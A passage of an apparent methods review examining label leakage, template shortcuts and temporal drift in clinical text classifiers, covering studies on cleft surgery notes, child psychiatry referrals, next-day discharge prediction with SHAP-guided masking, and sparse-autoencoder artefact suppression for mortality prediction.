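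The score therefore has the same weakness as one from a random split. If "wish proceed" came from a template that the cleft team used until 2019, both the training and the test data would contain it, and the score would not show that the phrase stopped being useful in 2020. Grouping by patient doesn't help, because different patients' notes share the template.

The classifiers that separate first operations from revisions were less protected against leakage between training and test data. The data contain only nine cleft lip revisions, too few to keep each patient's notes together, so notes about the same child could appear in both sets. The team added synthetic notes written by GPT-4o to the training data and reached an AUROC of 1.0, but warns that this probably overstates how well the classifier would do elsewhere. For bone grafts, which also had only nine revisions, the AUROC was 0.49.

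Cox and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overfitting to templates. They think the risk is smaller, though still present, because the templates changed considerably between 2016 and 2024 and several surgeons wrote the notes. They expect training on notes from other hospitals to be the most effective remedy.

The argument is partly right. A phrase that occurs in only half of the years can't help the model identify operations in the other half, so the model has to learn other words as well. But a random forest can also learn one stock phrase from each template, and all of these phrases may be useless when the hospital introduces a new template. Adding notes from other hospitals would weaken phrases peculiar to Duke, but the model could still learn which phrases belong to which hospital, which would matter if the hospitals perform different mixes of operations.

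Splitting the existing notes by date would be a more direct test. If the operations were spread evenly over the years, training on 2016–2022 and testing on 2023–2024 would leave roughly 23 test cases for each of the three most common cleft operations, enough to detect a collapse in performance but not a moderate decline. Only about seven of the 32 operations to correct speech problems caused by the palate would fall in the test set.

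The team could also try training the classifier only on each note's description of the operation, which would need no new data. Their software already separates the notes into sections, and a phrase about wishing to proceed probably comes from the section on the reasons for surgery. Leaving that section out would remove such phrases, and the change in score would show how much the classifier depended on them. Template wording has also affected models that predict death in hospital, where the text contains fewer direct cues.

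### Psychiatric decisions before and after a long gap

In *Predicting Clinical Management Decisions from Referral Information in Child and Adolescent Psychiatry*, Güneysu and Benk Ayaz (2026) split their data by time. When another department at a university hospital in Tokat, Turkey, refers a child to psychiatry, the psychiatrist sees the child and writes a reply. Güneysu and Benk Ayaz test whether the referral predicts six kinds of decision recorded in that reply, which serve as the labels.

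A psychiatrist coded the decisions, and a second psychiatrist independently recoded 150 replies with almost the same results. Their agreement on what the replies record doesn't establish what the children needed, because a child may have needed psychosocial support even if no decision about it was recorded.

The predictors were the referral note, age, sex and the referring department. The researchers left out the reply because the labels came from it. This avoided the kind of leakage that occurs when a hospital note mentions a discharge planned for the next day. They trained a logistic regression for each decision on 447 patients from 2013 to 2019 and tested it, unchanged, on 209 patients from 2022 to 2025. The data include no records from 2017, when the service was short of clinicians, or from 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic disrupted it.

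The sources of referrals changed a great deal between the periods. The anaesthesiology outpatient clinic sent 0.4% of the patients in the earlier period and 17.7% in the later one. The share from paediatric outpatient clinics fell from 34.7% to 22.0%, and the share from paediatric intensive care fell from 16.8% to 8.1%. The table gives the rate of each decision in both periods and the models' performance. "Safety" covers urgent protection and where the patient should go next, and "liaison" means coordination with the medical team.

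| Decision | Rate, 2013–2019 | Rate, 2022–2025 | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, 2022–2025 | PR-AUC, cross-validation | PR-AUC, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 46.5% | 48.3% | 0.670 | 0.664 | 0.662 | 0.663 |
| Psychosocial support | 24.6% | 10.5% | 0.585 | 0.532 | 0.282 | 0.136 |
| Additional assessment | 13.6% | 19.1% | 0.660 | 0.587 | 0.300 | 0.282 |
| Follow-up | 68.5% | 45.9% | 0.671 | 0.649 | 0.721 | 0.586 |
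| Safety | 16.3% | 12.4% | 0.901 | 0.781 | 0.623 | 0.415 |
| Liaison | 18.1% | 31.1% | 0.747 | 0.774 | 0.478 | 0.575 |

The cross-validation covers all 656 patients, including the later ones, so comparing it with the later test shows only roughly how much performance fell. Güneysu and Benk Ayaz stress that the psychosocial support model performed close to chance in the later test, but it was weak in cross-validation too. The safety model's AUROC fell the most, by 0.12. For liaison, much of the rise in PR-AUC may reflect the higher rate of liaison cases.

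The models' probabilities got worse by more than their rankings did. For psychosocial support, additional assessment and follow-up, the Brier score on the later patients was worse than if the model had always predicted the later rate (0.254 against 0.248 for follow-up). A hospital wouldn't know the later rates in advance, but it could estimate them from the first few months of new patients and adjust the model. The researchers made no such adjustment because they wanted to test the old models as they were.

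Decision rates may also have changed because different clinicians were making the decisions. The data no longer identify the clinicians. If later psychiatrists were less likely to recommend psychosocial support, or to record it, the same referral would lead to a different label. This kind of concept drift is a particular risk when the label is a decision.

### Departments as proxies, and what the text added

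The safety model relied heavily on the referring department. Psychiatrists recorded a safety decision for 54.3% of the patients from paediatric intensive care but for only one of the 201 patients from the paediatric outpatient clinic. The department is a proxy for how ill or endangered a child is, and perhaps also for local referral habits. Its association with safety decisions fell from 0.57 to 0.37 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in the later period. This change may explain part of the model's drop in performance, and an audit limited to words would have missed it.

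To make the departments less specific to one hospital, the researchers had merged numbered clinics and administrative units into 17 clinical categories, much as Murayama and colleagues replaced politicians' names with their offices. On the later patients, this raised the AUROC by 0.042 for liaison and 0.019 for safety, but lowered the PR-AUC for additional assessment by 0.039.

To measure what the referral notes added, they compared the full models with models that used only age, sex and department. On the later patients, the change in PR-AUC from adding the text ranged from −0.061 for psychosocial support to +0.084 for safety. No change was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With 209 patients, the confidence intervals are too wide to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

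The text seems to play a larger role in the SHAP analysis. The researchers refitted each model on all 656 patients, computed mean absolute SHAP values and summed them separately for the text, the department, age and sex. The text accounted for 45% to 66% of the total for five of the decisions. For safety, its share was 31%, less than the department's 35%. Güneysu and Benk Ayaz point out that these shares describe how a model uses its inputs, not whether the text improves later predictions.

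They summed the absolute values of individual words, which also favours the text. Suppose the department raises a prediction by 0.30, five words raise it by 0.05 each and another five lower it by 0.05 each. The words have no net effect, but their absolute values sum to 0.50, so the text accounts for 62% of the total. Adding the signed values of all words in each note before taking the absolute value would avoid this.

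The published shares also can't be used to identify an era-specific word, because they combine all words and both periods. Token-level results would be easy to compute for the logistic regression trained on 2013–2019. However, psychiatrists recorded psychosocial support for only 22 of the later patients, too few to tell whether the link between most words and that decision had changed.

### Describing how clinical notes have changed

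When there are too few documents for a word-by-word comparison, an auditor could start by finding out how the texts of two periods differ. *Interpreting Dataset Shift in Clinical Notes* (Vaez-Ghaemi, Jia and Agrawal, 2026) presents a benchmark for methods that describe such differences. The benchmark uses real clinical notes to construct pairs of datasets that differ in a known way, so a method's description can be checked against the actual difference. It has no outcome, decision or category to predict.

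Some of the constructed shifts involve a binary feature, which a note either has or lacks, and others involve a continuous one. In the psychiatric referrals, for example, the growing share from anaesthesiology would be a binary shift, while a gradual rise in patients' age would be continuous. The team also developed two ways to score the descriptions.

The paper's own method, SIReNs, selects representative notes from each dataset and uses them to explain how the datasets differ. It identified obvious binary shifts well but had trouble with subtle ones. On continuous shifts, it performed far worse than an oracle, a comparison method with access to the true answer.

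A method like this would probably detect a new group of patients sooner than a reworded stock sentence, which changes only a few words in each note. It also compares only the texts, so its description would not include "wish proceed" if the phrase were equally common in two periods but went with different operations in each. An auditor would need the labels to discover that change.

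## Discharge prediction with SHAP-guided masking

The psychiatric study avoided outcome leakage by leaving out the replies that recorded the decisions. That doesn't work for surgical notes, because a single note often describes both the patient's condition and the discharge plan. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, AuditBERT-Discharge, meant to remove only the language of the plan. It uses SHAP to find influential discharge terms, masks them in the training notes and retrains the classifier.

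The data cover 1,956 hospital stays for elective spine surgery at one academic medical centre. In 438 of them (22%), the patient went home the day after the operation. The classifier has to predict these next-day discharges from the notes.

### Plans written before the discharge

A timestamp filter only checks when someone wrote a sentence, so it keeps a surgeon's "likely home tomorrow" from the evening of the operation even if the staff had already made the discharge decision.

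Written plans of this kind often appear about a day before discharge. In the data used in *Concurrent prediction of in-hospital mortality and length of stay*, clinicians recorded an expected discharge date during only 3.4% of elective admissions, typically 1.4 days before the patient left.

*From Sentiment to Signal* describes the same problem in predicting deaths, where notes about comfort care or bereavement support reflect a decision that staff have already made. It recommends searching the notes for such language as well as checking timestamps, and repeating the analysis without the last 24 and 48 hours of each stay. The last of these is hardly possible here, because removing even 24 hours would leave almost no postoperative notes for a patient who goes home the day after surgery.

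### From SHAP values to masked notes

Cho and colleagues had already described the approach in a paper of January 2026, which gives more of the settings. The method has five steps:

1. Train BioClinicalBERT, a version of BERT adapted to clinical text, on the notes with all words in place. The team froze the model's original parameters and trained a small set of added ones, about 1% of the total.
2. Compute SHAP values on the training notes only, so that the test notes can't influence the choice of words.
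3. Flag the tokens that have an extreme attribution (the January paper uses the 99th percentile as its threshold) and also appear in a preset list of discharge terms.
4. Replace the flagged words with the model's mask token throughout the training notes. This keeps the other words in their places.
5. Train a new model on the masked notes with the same settings, and test it on unmasked notes.

The January paper also uses fixed rules to mask some terms, including "discharge", "dispo" (disposition, where a patient goes next), "dc" and phrases such as "within 24 hours". The rules mask "tomorrow" only near words such as "go home", because a note can also mention a scan planned for tomorrow.

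Testing on unmasked notes is realistic because a hospital's new notes would contain the discharge terms. The table compares the model, before and after masking, with two other models. One is LightGBM, which combines many decision trees and used only structured data from the patient records. The other is a logistic regression that used word frequencies from the notes.

| Model | AUROC | PR-AUC | Precision | Recall | F1 | Brier score |
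|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioClinicalBERT before masking | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.093 |
| BioClinicalBERT after masking | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.071 |
| LightGBM, structured data | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.042 |
| Logistic regression, word frequencies | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.112 |

The January paper's test set has 392 patients, 88 of whom went home the next day. In a set like that, the first BioClinicalBERT model would flag about 98 patients, about 60 of them correctly. The retrained model would flag about 76, about 50 of them correctly. Masking would therefore avoid about 12 false alarms but cause the model to miss about 10 more discharges.

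With 88 discharges, the 95% confidence interval around an AUROC of 0.88 extends about 0.05 in each direction. Testing both models on the same patients makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the drop of 0.03 could still be due to chance.

### What a lower score can mean

Cho and colleagues argue that the audit aims to constrain what the model learns, and that a lower score can be acceptable. This is reasonable because the test notes contain the same planning language as the training notes. A model scores higher on this test if it uses "home tomorrow", so a successful remedy should lower the score. But removing useful and legitimate words would also lower the score.

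The size of the drop is also hard to interpret. If the first model's accuracy had come mainly from discharge terms, masking them should have lowered AUROC by more than 0.03. Either the terms mattered less than their SHAP values suggested, or the retrained model relied on other words that carry much the same information.

The January paper reports that attributions moved from discharge terms towards words about pain, symptoms and physical function. This is the intended result, but the paper describes it only qualitatively. A simple way to measure it would be to delete the discharge terms from the test notes and record how much both models' predictions change.

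Patients whose discharge plans changed would be an even better test. Some notes presumably say "home tomorrow" about a patient who then developed a fever and stayed. A model that copies the plan should predict these cases wrongly, and the retrained model should do better on them. The 1,956 stays may include few such patients, but they are the ones for whom a prediction could add information that the note lacks.

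### A better Brier score without masking

The clearest improvement was in the Brier score, which fell from 0.093 to 0.071. The retrained model ranked patients slightly worse, so this gain probably came from predicted probabilities that better matched how often patients went home.

Masking may not have been necessary to improve the Brier score. According to the January paper, training gave extra weight to next-day discharges, the less common class. Such weighting helps a model find rare outcomes but tends to make their predicted probabilities too high. Anything that lowers those probabilities can then improve the Brier score, even if the model still uses a shortcut.

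The usual remedy is to recalibrate the probabilities without masking any words. The January paper did this for several classifiers that combined notes with structured data. For logistic regression, recalibration lowered the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.14, while the AUROC hardly changed (0.78 and 0.79). The team fitted and scored the recalibration on the same validation patients, so the gain may be slightly overstated, but it is larger than the gain from masking. Recalibrating the unmasked BioClinicalBERT model would show whether masking adds anything to calibration.

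### Mask tokens and the missing control

Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare their results with those from masking random words, so the effects could come from masking in general. They also warn that the mask symbols could become predictive.

The second problem could explain the more cautious predictions. If "discharge" and "dispo" occur mostly in the notes of patients who go home the next day, the mask tokens that replace them will too, and the model can learn that a mask token means discharge. The test notes contain no mask tokens, so the model would predict fewer discharges. Recall would fall and precision might rise, as they did here, even though the model had only replaced one shortcut with another.

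Masking random words as well, until mask tokens are equally common in both classes, would remove this cue. Replacing the discharge terms with ordinary words would also work, as long as the replacements don't occur mainly in one class.

In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) show how to compare attribution-guided masking with random masking. They masked the 10% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured its performance. They then recomputed the attributions with the new model, masked the next 10%, and continued until no tokens were left. At each step, they compared the result with masking the same share of tokens at random. If an attribution method identifies the important tokens, performance should fall faster than with random masking.

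One of the team's eight datasets consists of hospital notes about diabetes, averaging more than 2,000 tokens. On these notes, the gradient method could be distinguished from random masking only when the team recomputed the attributions after each round. When they ranked the words only once, words that duplicated the masked ones kept performance up.

AuditBERT-Discharge masks only once. If notes that say "home tomorrow" also tend to say "prescriptions sent to pharmacy", the retrained model can switch to the prescriptions. A second round of SHAP on the retrained model would probably reveal this. (Madsen and colleagues left SHAP out of their own comparison because computing it for every document at every step would have taken too long. A second round for about 1,250 training notes is much more manageable.)

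### What SHAP adds to a preset list

The method masks only words on a preset list, so SHAP can only confirm proxies that someone already suspected. Even if "walker delivered to room" had the highest attribution in every note, it would stay in the text because it isn't on the list. The January paper acknowledges that its list covers a narrow set of explicit terms and may miss subtler traces of how staff write notes.

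SHAP affects the selection only by sparing the listed words that the first model hardly used. This might preserve some harmless text, but the retrained model could then rely on a synonym that received little credit in the first model. The team doesn't report the obvious comparison, which is masking the whole list without computing SHAP values.

Having clinicians read the influential words that are *not* on the list would be more informative. They would recognise a delivered walker as part of a discharge plan and could add it to the list before the next round. This takes more work than an automatic rule, but it uses SHAP to find proxies the list misses. It also avoids the opposite mistake of masking every token with a high attribution, which would remove useful medical words too. The investor study had this problem when it masked volatile tokens without checking what they meant.

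### The years of the notes

The team split the patients at random, so the training and test notes come from the same years. The results are therefore about outcome leakage and don't show whether any word lost its meaning from one period to the next.

A temporal split looks feasible. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Conscious Modeling for Next-Day Discharge Prediction Using Clinical Notes*, used 2,000 notes on spine surgery at the University of California, Irvine, from 2018 to 2023. These years include the pandemic, so training a model on the earlier notes and testing it on the later ones could reveal words tied to the pandemic. A phrase about a coronavirus test before admission might be an era-specific proxy. AuditBERT-Discharge would not mask it because it isn't a discharge term.

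In the same paper, LightGBM trained on word frequencies, with discharge terms masked, reached an AUROC of 0.80, which suggests that the notes also contain useful information beyond the obvious terms. Some of this performance may come from medical details and some from planning language that the masking rules missed. BioClinicalBERT scored only 0.55 there, but the team had trained it on a tenth of the notes for a single pass, so the result is weak evidence about the model.

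### Different notes for different outcomes

The January paper describes how the team chose the notes for each patient. For patients who went home the day after surgery, it kept only notes from the day of surgery. For everyone else, it removed notes from the day before discharge onwards. Counting the day of surgery as day 0, the rule has these effects:

| Discharge | Label | Notes kept |
|---|---|---|
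| Day 1 | Next-day discharge | Day 0 |
| Day 2 | Longer stay | Day 0 |
| Day 3 | Longer stay | Days 0 and 1 |
| Day 5 | Longer stay | Days 0 to 3 |

A note that mentions "postoperative day 2" can therefore only belong to a patient who stayed longer. The model could learn to detect such phrases, or anything that happens late in a stay, without learning who is ready to leave. Cho and colleagues don't list this among their limitations, but *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) describes a very similar leak as common. In its example, the data for patients with sepsis end when the sepsis begins, while the data for other patients cover the whole stay, so the time since admission reveals the label.

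The rule also treats planning language differently in the two classes, because it keeps notes from the day before discharge for patients who leave on day 1 and removes them for everyone else. If staff wrote "home tomorrow" about a patient on day 4 of a five-day stay, the model never receives that note. *Temporal bias in case-control design* warns more generally that features close to the outcome can look too important if the study period doesn't match the information clinicians have when they make a prediction.

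How much the rule matters depends on the data. BioClinicalBERT reads at most 512 tokens, so if the team joined each patient's notes in order, the later notes may often have been cut off. Patients who left on day 2 also have the same window as those who left on day 1. But no hospital could apply the rule to new patients, because it requires knowing when they will leave. Keeping only the notes from the day of surgery for every patient would solve the problem. This would remove "postoperative day 2" from the data and keep "home tomorrow", which would still predict discharge.

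### When the plan is a legitimate input

Cho and colleagues acknowledge that some of the masked language may reflect legitimate discharge planning. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model to Aid Discharge Processes* (Safavi, Khaniyev and colleagues, 2019) used such language on purpose to predict which surgical patients would leave within 24 hours. Its neural network combined test results, medication and other data with phrases found in case managers' notes, including "home today", "discharge today" and "is medically ready", and had an AUROC of 0.84.

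Whether these phrases are a problem depends on who uses the prediction. A bed manager who needs to know how many beds will be free tomorrow can use the surgeons' plans, and collecting them automatically would save phone calls, but a surgeon learns nothing from a prediction that repeats their own note.

A trial by Safavi and colleagues shows how a model that does more than repeat the discharge plan might help ward staff. Of 605 patients on two surgical floors, 136 left later than the model predicted. The team found no clinical reason for 65 of these delays, some of which occurred because staff were late to follow up on the patient's progress. A model that relies on notes such as "home tomorrow" would tend to miss these patients, since nobody had planned their discharge yet.

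A hospital could settle the question by deciding when the model runs. If it runs as soon as the operation ends, the evening note doesn't exist yet and nobody has to mask it. If it runs at midnight, the plan is already available, and the hospital should compare the model with simply reading the plan.

### The January paper and its outcome rates

The January paper doesn't independently support the method, because it apparently used the same patients. It gives the cohort size as 1,251, but its training, validation and test sets contain 1,251, 313 and 392 patients, a total of 1,956. It also reports the same results for LightGBM and for BioClinicalBERT before and after masking, with the Brier scores rounded.

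The January paper adds a test of classifiers that combine the notes with structured data. Before SHAP-guided masking, LightGBM had an AUROC of 0.92 and detected most next-day discharges. After masking, LightGBM, a random forest and XGBoost (another method based on decision trees) predicted that every patient would stay. These are the three classifiers mentioned earlier with an AUROC of about 0.9 and an F1 of 0. The paper attributes their failure to the masking and suggests choosing a lower cut-off or masking fewer words.

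Another explanation, supported by the figures, is that few patients in that test went home the next day. A model that predicts that everyone will stay is right only about the patients who do. These models were right 96% of the time, so only about 4% of the patients can have gone home. In the validation set used before masking, 22% did (70 of 313). When discharges are this rare, models will often give no patient a probability above 0.5, whatever words they can read.

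The lower Brier scores after masking are no better as evidence. The three tree-based models' scores fell from about 0.10 to between 0.02 and 0.03, but always predicting 4% would score 0.038. The fixed rules had apparently already removed explicit discharge terms from the notes used before masking, so a second round of masking from a similar list shouldn't have changed much. The paper doesn't explain the different rates, and the before-and-after comparison of these models is not usable without an explanation.

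The main results may have a similar problem. If 22% of the patients in LightGBM's test set went home the next day, its precision of 0.69 and recall of 0.62 would mean that about 15% of its predictions were wrong. At a cut-off of 0.5, each wrong prediction has a squared error of at least 0.25, so the Brier score would be at least 0.037 even if every correct prediction had a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The reported score of 0.042 is only slightly higher, which leaves almost no room for correct predictions with less extreme probabilities. A lower discharge rate would fit the figures better. If it was 10%, always predicting a 10% probability would give a Brier score of 0.09, about the same as BioClinicalBERT's before masking.

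### Diagnosis codes that arrive after the outcome

LightGBM's AUROC of 0.95 suggests that a hospital could predict discharges well without using the notes. Cho and colleagues report that the model relied mainly on procedure codes and demographics. They regard coded data as more reliable over time than text, although codes, like text, can leak outcomes.

Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, demonstrated this with 422,534 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database of patient records. They predicted death in hospital using only the diagnosis codes from the same admission. Their three types of model had AUROCs between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than published models that used many more kinds of data.

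The team ranked the codes by odds ratios and by the tree-based models' built-in importance scores. Brain death, cardiac arrest and palliative care were among the strongest predictors. Hospitals finalise these codes only after the patient has left or died, so they would not be available for a prediction during the stay. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* adds that the codes usually don't show when staff made the diagnosis.

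The 20 most important codes for XGBoost included a less obvious one, for a superficial injury to the cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that when clinicians take the time to record a minor injury, the patient is probably stable. A preset list of words about death would have missed this proxy, much as a list of discharge terms would miss a mention of a delivered walker.

The mistake is common. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 prediction studies based on MIMIC data, favouring those with the most citations per year. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome of the same admission, 37 used that admission's diagnosis codes as inputs, although the databases' documentation warns against this.

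A temporal split doesn't remove this kind of leakage. The team ordered admissions by date before dividing them, and the AUROC was still above 0.97. MIMIC-IV shifts its dates to protect patients' privacy, so this order may be wrong, but a code for brain death would predict death in any year. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using only data that the record system had already stored at the time of prediction. That would exclude late diagnosis codes without any attribution method. It would also show whether the procedure codes behind LightGBM's 0.95 existed on the evening of the operation or came from the final bill. The phrase "likely home tomorrow" would remain, because the system stores it as soon as the surgeon saves the note.

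## Mortality prediction with artefacts removed inside the model

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, remove artefacts from the numbers that the model computes from clinical notes, without changing the words of the notes. They use "artefacts" to mean traces of documentation, such as line breaks and template wording, that don't reflect the patient's condition. Their method, CAST (Concept-guided Artifact Suppression Tuning), predicts death within 30 days of leaving hospital.

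The data are 49,832 discharge notes about 39,705 patients from MIMIC-IV, which comes from one hospital in Boston. The outcomes come from a death registry. The dataset excludes patients who died in hospital or went to a hospice. About 1,830 of the notes (3.7%) belong to patients who died within 30 days.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and updates it at each layer using information from other tokens. ClinicalBERT, one of the two models in the study, has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers. A single number usually has no clear meaning, because the model spreads each piece of information over many numbers and uses each number for many purposes.

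A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites such a vector as a sum of a few reusable parts. Its encoder turns the vector **h** into 8,192 activations, and all but the 64 largest become zero. Each activation *zⱼ* belongs to a feature with a fixed direction **w***ⱼ*, which is itself a vector of 768 numbers. The decoder multiplies each direction by its activation and adds up the results:

**ĥ** = Σⱼ *zⱼ***w***ⱼ* (plus a constant vector in most versions)

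Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make **ĥ** as close as possible to **h**. With only 64 features available per token, the reconstruction is closer when each feature specialises in something that recurs, such as mentions of lung disease or the start of a list item. Training uses neither a predefined list of features nor the outcomes.

Mu and Chen trained their autoencoders on about 410 million tokens from 200,000 MIMIC notes, using vectors from layer 8 or 11. The version described here is TopK. They also tried BatchTopK, which selects the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, and Matryoshka, which arranges the features in nested groups from coarse to fine.

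### Labelling the features

Each feature is at first identified only by a number, so the team had to work out what it responds to. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model from Google, the ten tokens that most activated that feature, along with the surrounding text. The model wrote a short description of the feature, assigned it to one of seven categories and labelled it as related to mortality or not. For medical features, it also proposed search terms and picked diagnosis codes from the results.

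The team ran this classification three times per feature. A feature went on the suppression list only if all three runs labelled it as unrelated to mortality and as an artefact of formatting or de-identification, which replaces names and dates with placeholders. Only 44% to 51% of the features labelled an artefact in at least one run met this standard.

### Subtracting the artefacts

The team inserted the finished autoencoder at its layer and trained only the layers above it, together with the part that makes the prediction. For every token *t*, CAST subtracts the contributions of the listed features before passing the vector on:

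**h**′*ₜ* = **h***ₜ* − Σⱼ *zₜⱼ***w***ⱼ*, summed over the artefact features

In an invented example with three numbers instead of 768, a token has the vector (2.1, 1.0, 0.4). The autoencoder finds a "palliative care" feature with direction (1, 0, 0) and activation 2.0, and a "list item" feature with direction (0, 1, 0) and activation 1.0. Together they reconstruct (2.0, 1.0, 0). Passing on this reconstruction would lose the remaining (0.1, 0, 0.4), which might contain clinical information. CAST instead subtracts only the "list item" contribution from the original vector, which leaves (2.1, 0, 0.4).

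The example is simpler than a real model. A 768-dimensional space can have at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so many of the 8,192 features overlap, and subtracting one slightly changes others.

### Scoring the remaining features

After training, CAST estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Let *s* be the logit for death and **g***ₜ* its gradient, which gives the sensitivity of *s* to each number in the vector of token *t*. The attribution of feature *j* in a note is

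*Aⱼ* = Σₜ *zₜⱼ* (**g***ₜ* · **w***ⱼ*)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the products. If the gradient in the example is (0.5, −0.3, 0.2), "palliative care" gets 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0, so removing the feature should lower the logit by about 1.0. This is approximate because the gradient changes as the feature is removed.

To check the approximation, the team removed about 180 features from each of 30 notes, one at a time, and measured the actual effect of each removal. The rank correlation between the approximate and exact effects averaged 0.976. The approximate sizes were less accurate, with an average error equal to 38% of the average effect. The scores are therefore good for ranking features but poor for estimating how much risk each one added. Computing them for the whole test set took about six minutes on one graphics processor.

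However, the exact effect is measured by deleting one feature at a time, which hides redundant features just as it hides redundant words. In the published examples, two features of the same autoencoder respond to the stock line "activity status: ambulatory - independent". If they are redundant, both the exact and the approximate scores can understate them. Shapley values with features as the players would divide the credit between them, but would require many more model runs.

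### Results, and the comparison with deleting text

The most important comparison is with a baseline that deletes the identified artefacts from the notes before training. The table gives the results for the TopK version of CAST. Clinical-Longformer processes up to 4,096 tokens at once, compared with 512 for ClinicalBERT. Longer notes are split into overlapping pieces for both models. The tuned F1 uses the cut-off that worked best on the validation set.

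| Model and layer | Method | AUROC | PR-AUC | F1, tuned | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 11 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.832 | 0.231 | 0.294 | 0.091 |
| | Artefacts deleted from text | 0.855 | 0.245 | 0.300 | 0.125 |
| | CAST | 0.858 | 0.246 | 0.300 | 0.088 |
| ClinicalBERT, 8 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.825 | 0.209 | 0.261 | 0.082 |
| | Artefacts deleted from text | 0.823 | 0.185 | 0.290 | 0.091 |
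| | CAST | 0.843 | 0.236 | 0.270 | 0.084 |
| Longformer, 11 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.867 | 0.265 | 0.329 | 0.191 |
| | Artefacts deleted from text | 0.857 | 0.265 | 0.324 | 0.136 |
| | CAST | 0.874 | 0.270 | 0.341 | 0.122 |
| Longformer, 8 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.856 | 0.243 | 0.279 | 0.151 |
| | Artefacts deleted from text | 0.837 | 0.230 | 0.284 | 0.130 |
| | CAST | 0.852 | 0.236 | 0.309 | 0.090 |

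CAST had a higher AUROC than the deletion baseline in all four settings, but only by 0.003 for ClinicalBERT at layer 11, where deleting text achieved almost all of CAST's improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. In the other three settings, deletion lowered the AUROC slightly, while CAST raised it in two of them.

The comparison favours CAST, but not by enough to show that it works better than deletion. Mu and Chen don't list the text that the deletion baseline removed, so the baseline may have covered fewer artefacts than CAST did. They also trained each model only once and did not test whether the differences between CAST and deletion could be due to chance.

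The team ran significance tests comparing the TopK and Matryoshka versions with ordinary fine-tuning in all four settings. AUROC improved significantly in four of the eight comparisons, but PR-AUC and tuned F1 did not improve significantly in any. The test set contains only about 270 deaths, so modest gains are hard to confirm. The tests also don't measure how much the scores would vary if the team retrained the models.

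*CLSGen* (2026) reports a mean AUROC of 0.858 over ten runs for an ordinary convolutional network trained from scratch on the same benchmark, equal to CAST's best result with ClinicalBERT. GPT-4, with no training for the task, had an F1 of 0.324, about the same as the best CAST model at the standard cut-off of 0.5.

### Better calibration from a poor starting point

The Brier score improved most consistently, significantly so in seven of the eight comparisons. But even the best CAST model in the main results, a Matryoshka version with a score of 0.051, did worse than always predicting the death rate, which would score about 0.035.

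As in the discharge study, the models probably overestimated risk because training gave extra weight to the rarer outcome, counting deaths about 26 times as heavily as survivals. CAST reduced the overestimation but did not remove it, and recalibrating the ordinary models would be an easier remedy.

Calibration also explains much of the gain in F1 at the standard cut-off. For Longformer at layer 8, the Matryoshka version raised F1 from 0.203 to 0.323 at that cut-off. With a cut-off tuned for each model, the scores were 0.279 and 0.307, and the difference was no longer significant.

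### Why removing a shortcut should not raise this score

In separate experiments on layer 11 of ClinicalBERT, the team blocked equal numbers of mortality-related and artefact features. Blocking mortality-related features lowered PR-AUC and F1, while blocking artefacts raised both. This is good evidence that the labels separate useful features from less useful ones, although the team did not compare these results with blocking random features.

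The gain also doesn't fit well with the idea that the artefacts were shortcuts. The test notes come from the same hospital and period as the training notes, so removing a useful shortcut should lower the score, as masking discharge terms did. The higher score suggests that the suppressed features were mostly noise that the model had overfitted, which happens easily with fewer than 1,400 deaths in the training data. Removing noise is worthwhile, but it is different from removing a cue that works in one period and fails in the next.

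In further experiments with ClinicalBERT, changing the number of features or the number active per token had little effect on the AUROC, which stayed between 0.850 and 0.858.

### Where the model looks and which concept it uses

Mu and Chen argue, with some justification, that token methods, including SHAP, identify where a model attends but not the concepts behind its prediction. If "discharge" has a high SHAP value, an auditor can't tell from that value alone whether the model is responding to fluid from a wound or to the patient's departure. Separate features could distinguish the two meanings. Features could also help with shortcuts that involve formatting or style, where SHAP may spread a large effect over hundreds of tokens. For example, a single feature that responds to every list marker would combine their effects.

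"Where a model attends" describes attention weights better than SHAP values, which measure how the output changes when tokens are removed. An autoencoder supplies directions rather than concepts, and a language model generates a tentative label for each direction from ten pieces of text. The attribution formula measures the direction's effect, whether or not the label is correct.

One published example shows how far a feature's label can differ from the text it responds to. The main results list "COPD exacerbation", a worsening of chronic lung disease, among the features that raise the predicted risk. According to the appendix, the feature responds to worsening symptoms in general. The sample text, "temp > 101.5, worsening pain", looks like the standard advice on when to call a doctor after an operation. An auditor who read only the label would think the model had recognised a lung disease,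 but token attributions would at least let them start from the actual words.

### Errors by the labelling model

The three labelling runs agreed fairly well, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.75 to 0.81 for artefacts, where 1 is perfect. But all three used the same model and the same ten pieces of text, so they could easily repeat the same mistake. No clinician checked the labels, which the team lists as a limitation.

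Gemini also classified 71% to 80% of the features as mortality-related, which suggests that almost anything medical qualified. Template wording can therefore be mistaken for clinical evidence. The largest positive attribution in the appendix is for a feature representing a soft abdomen with normal bowel sounds, whose sample text is "abd : soft , nt , nd , normal". These findings are reassuring, so it's odd that they raise the predicted risk of death. The feature may partly reflect how certain doctors or departments write up an examination. The shorter list in the main results omits this feature.

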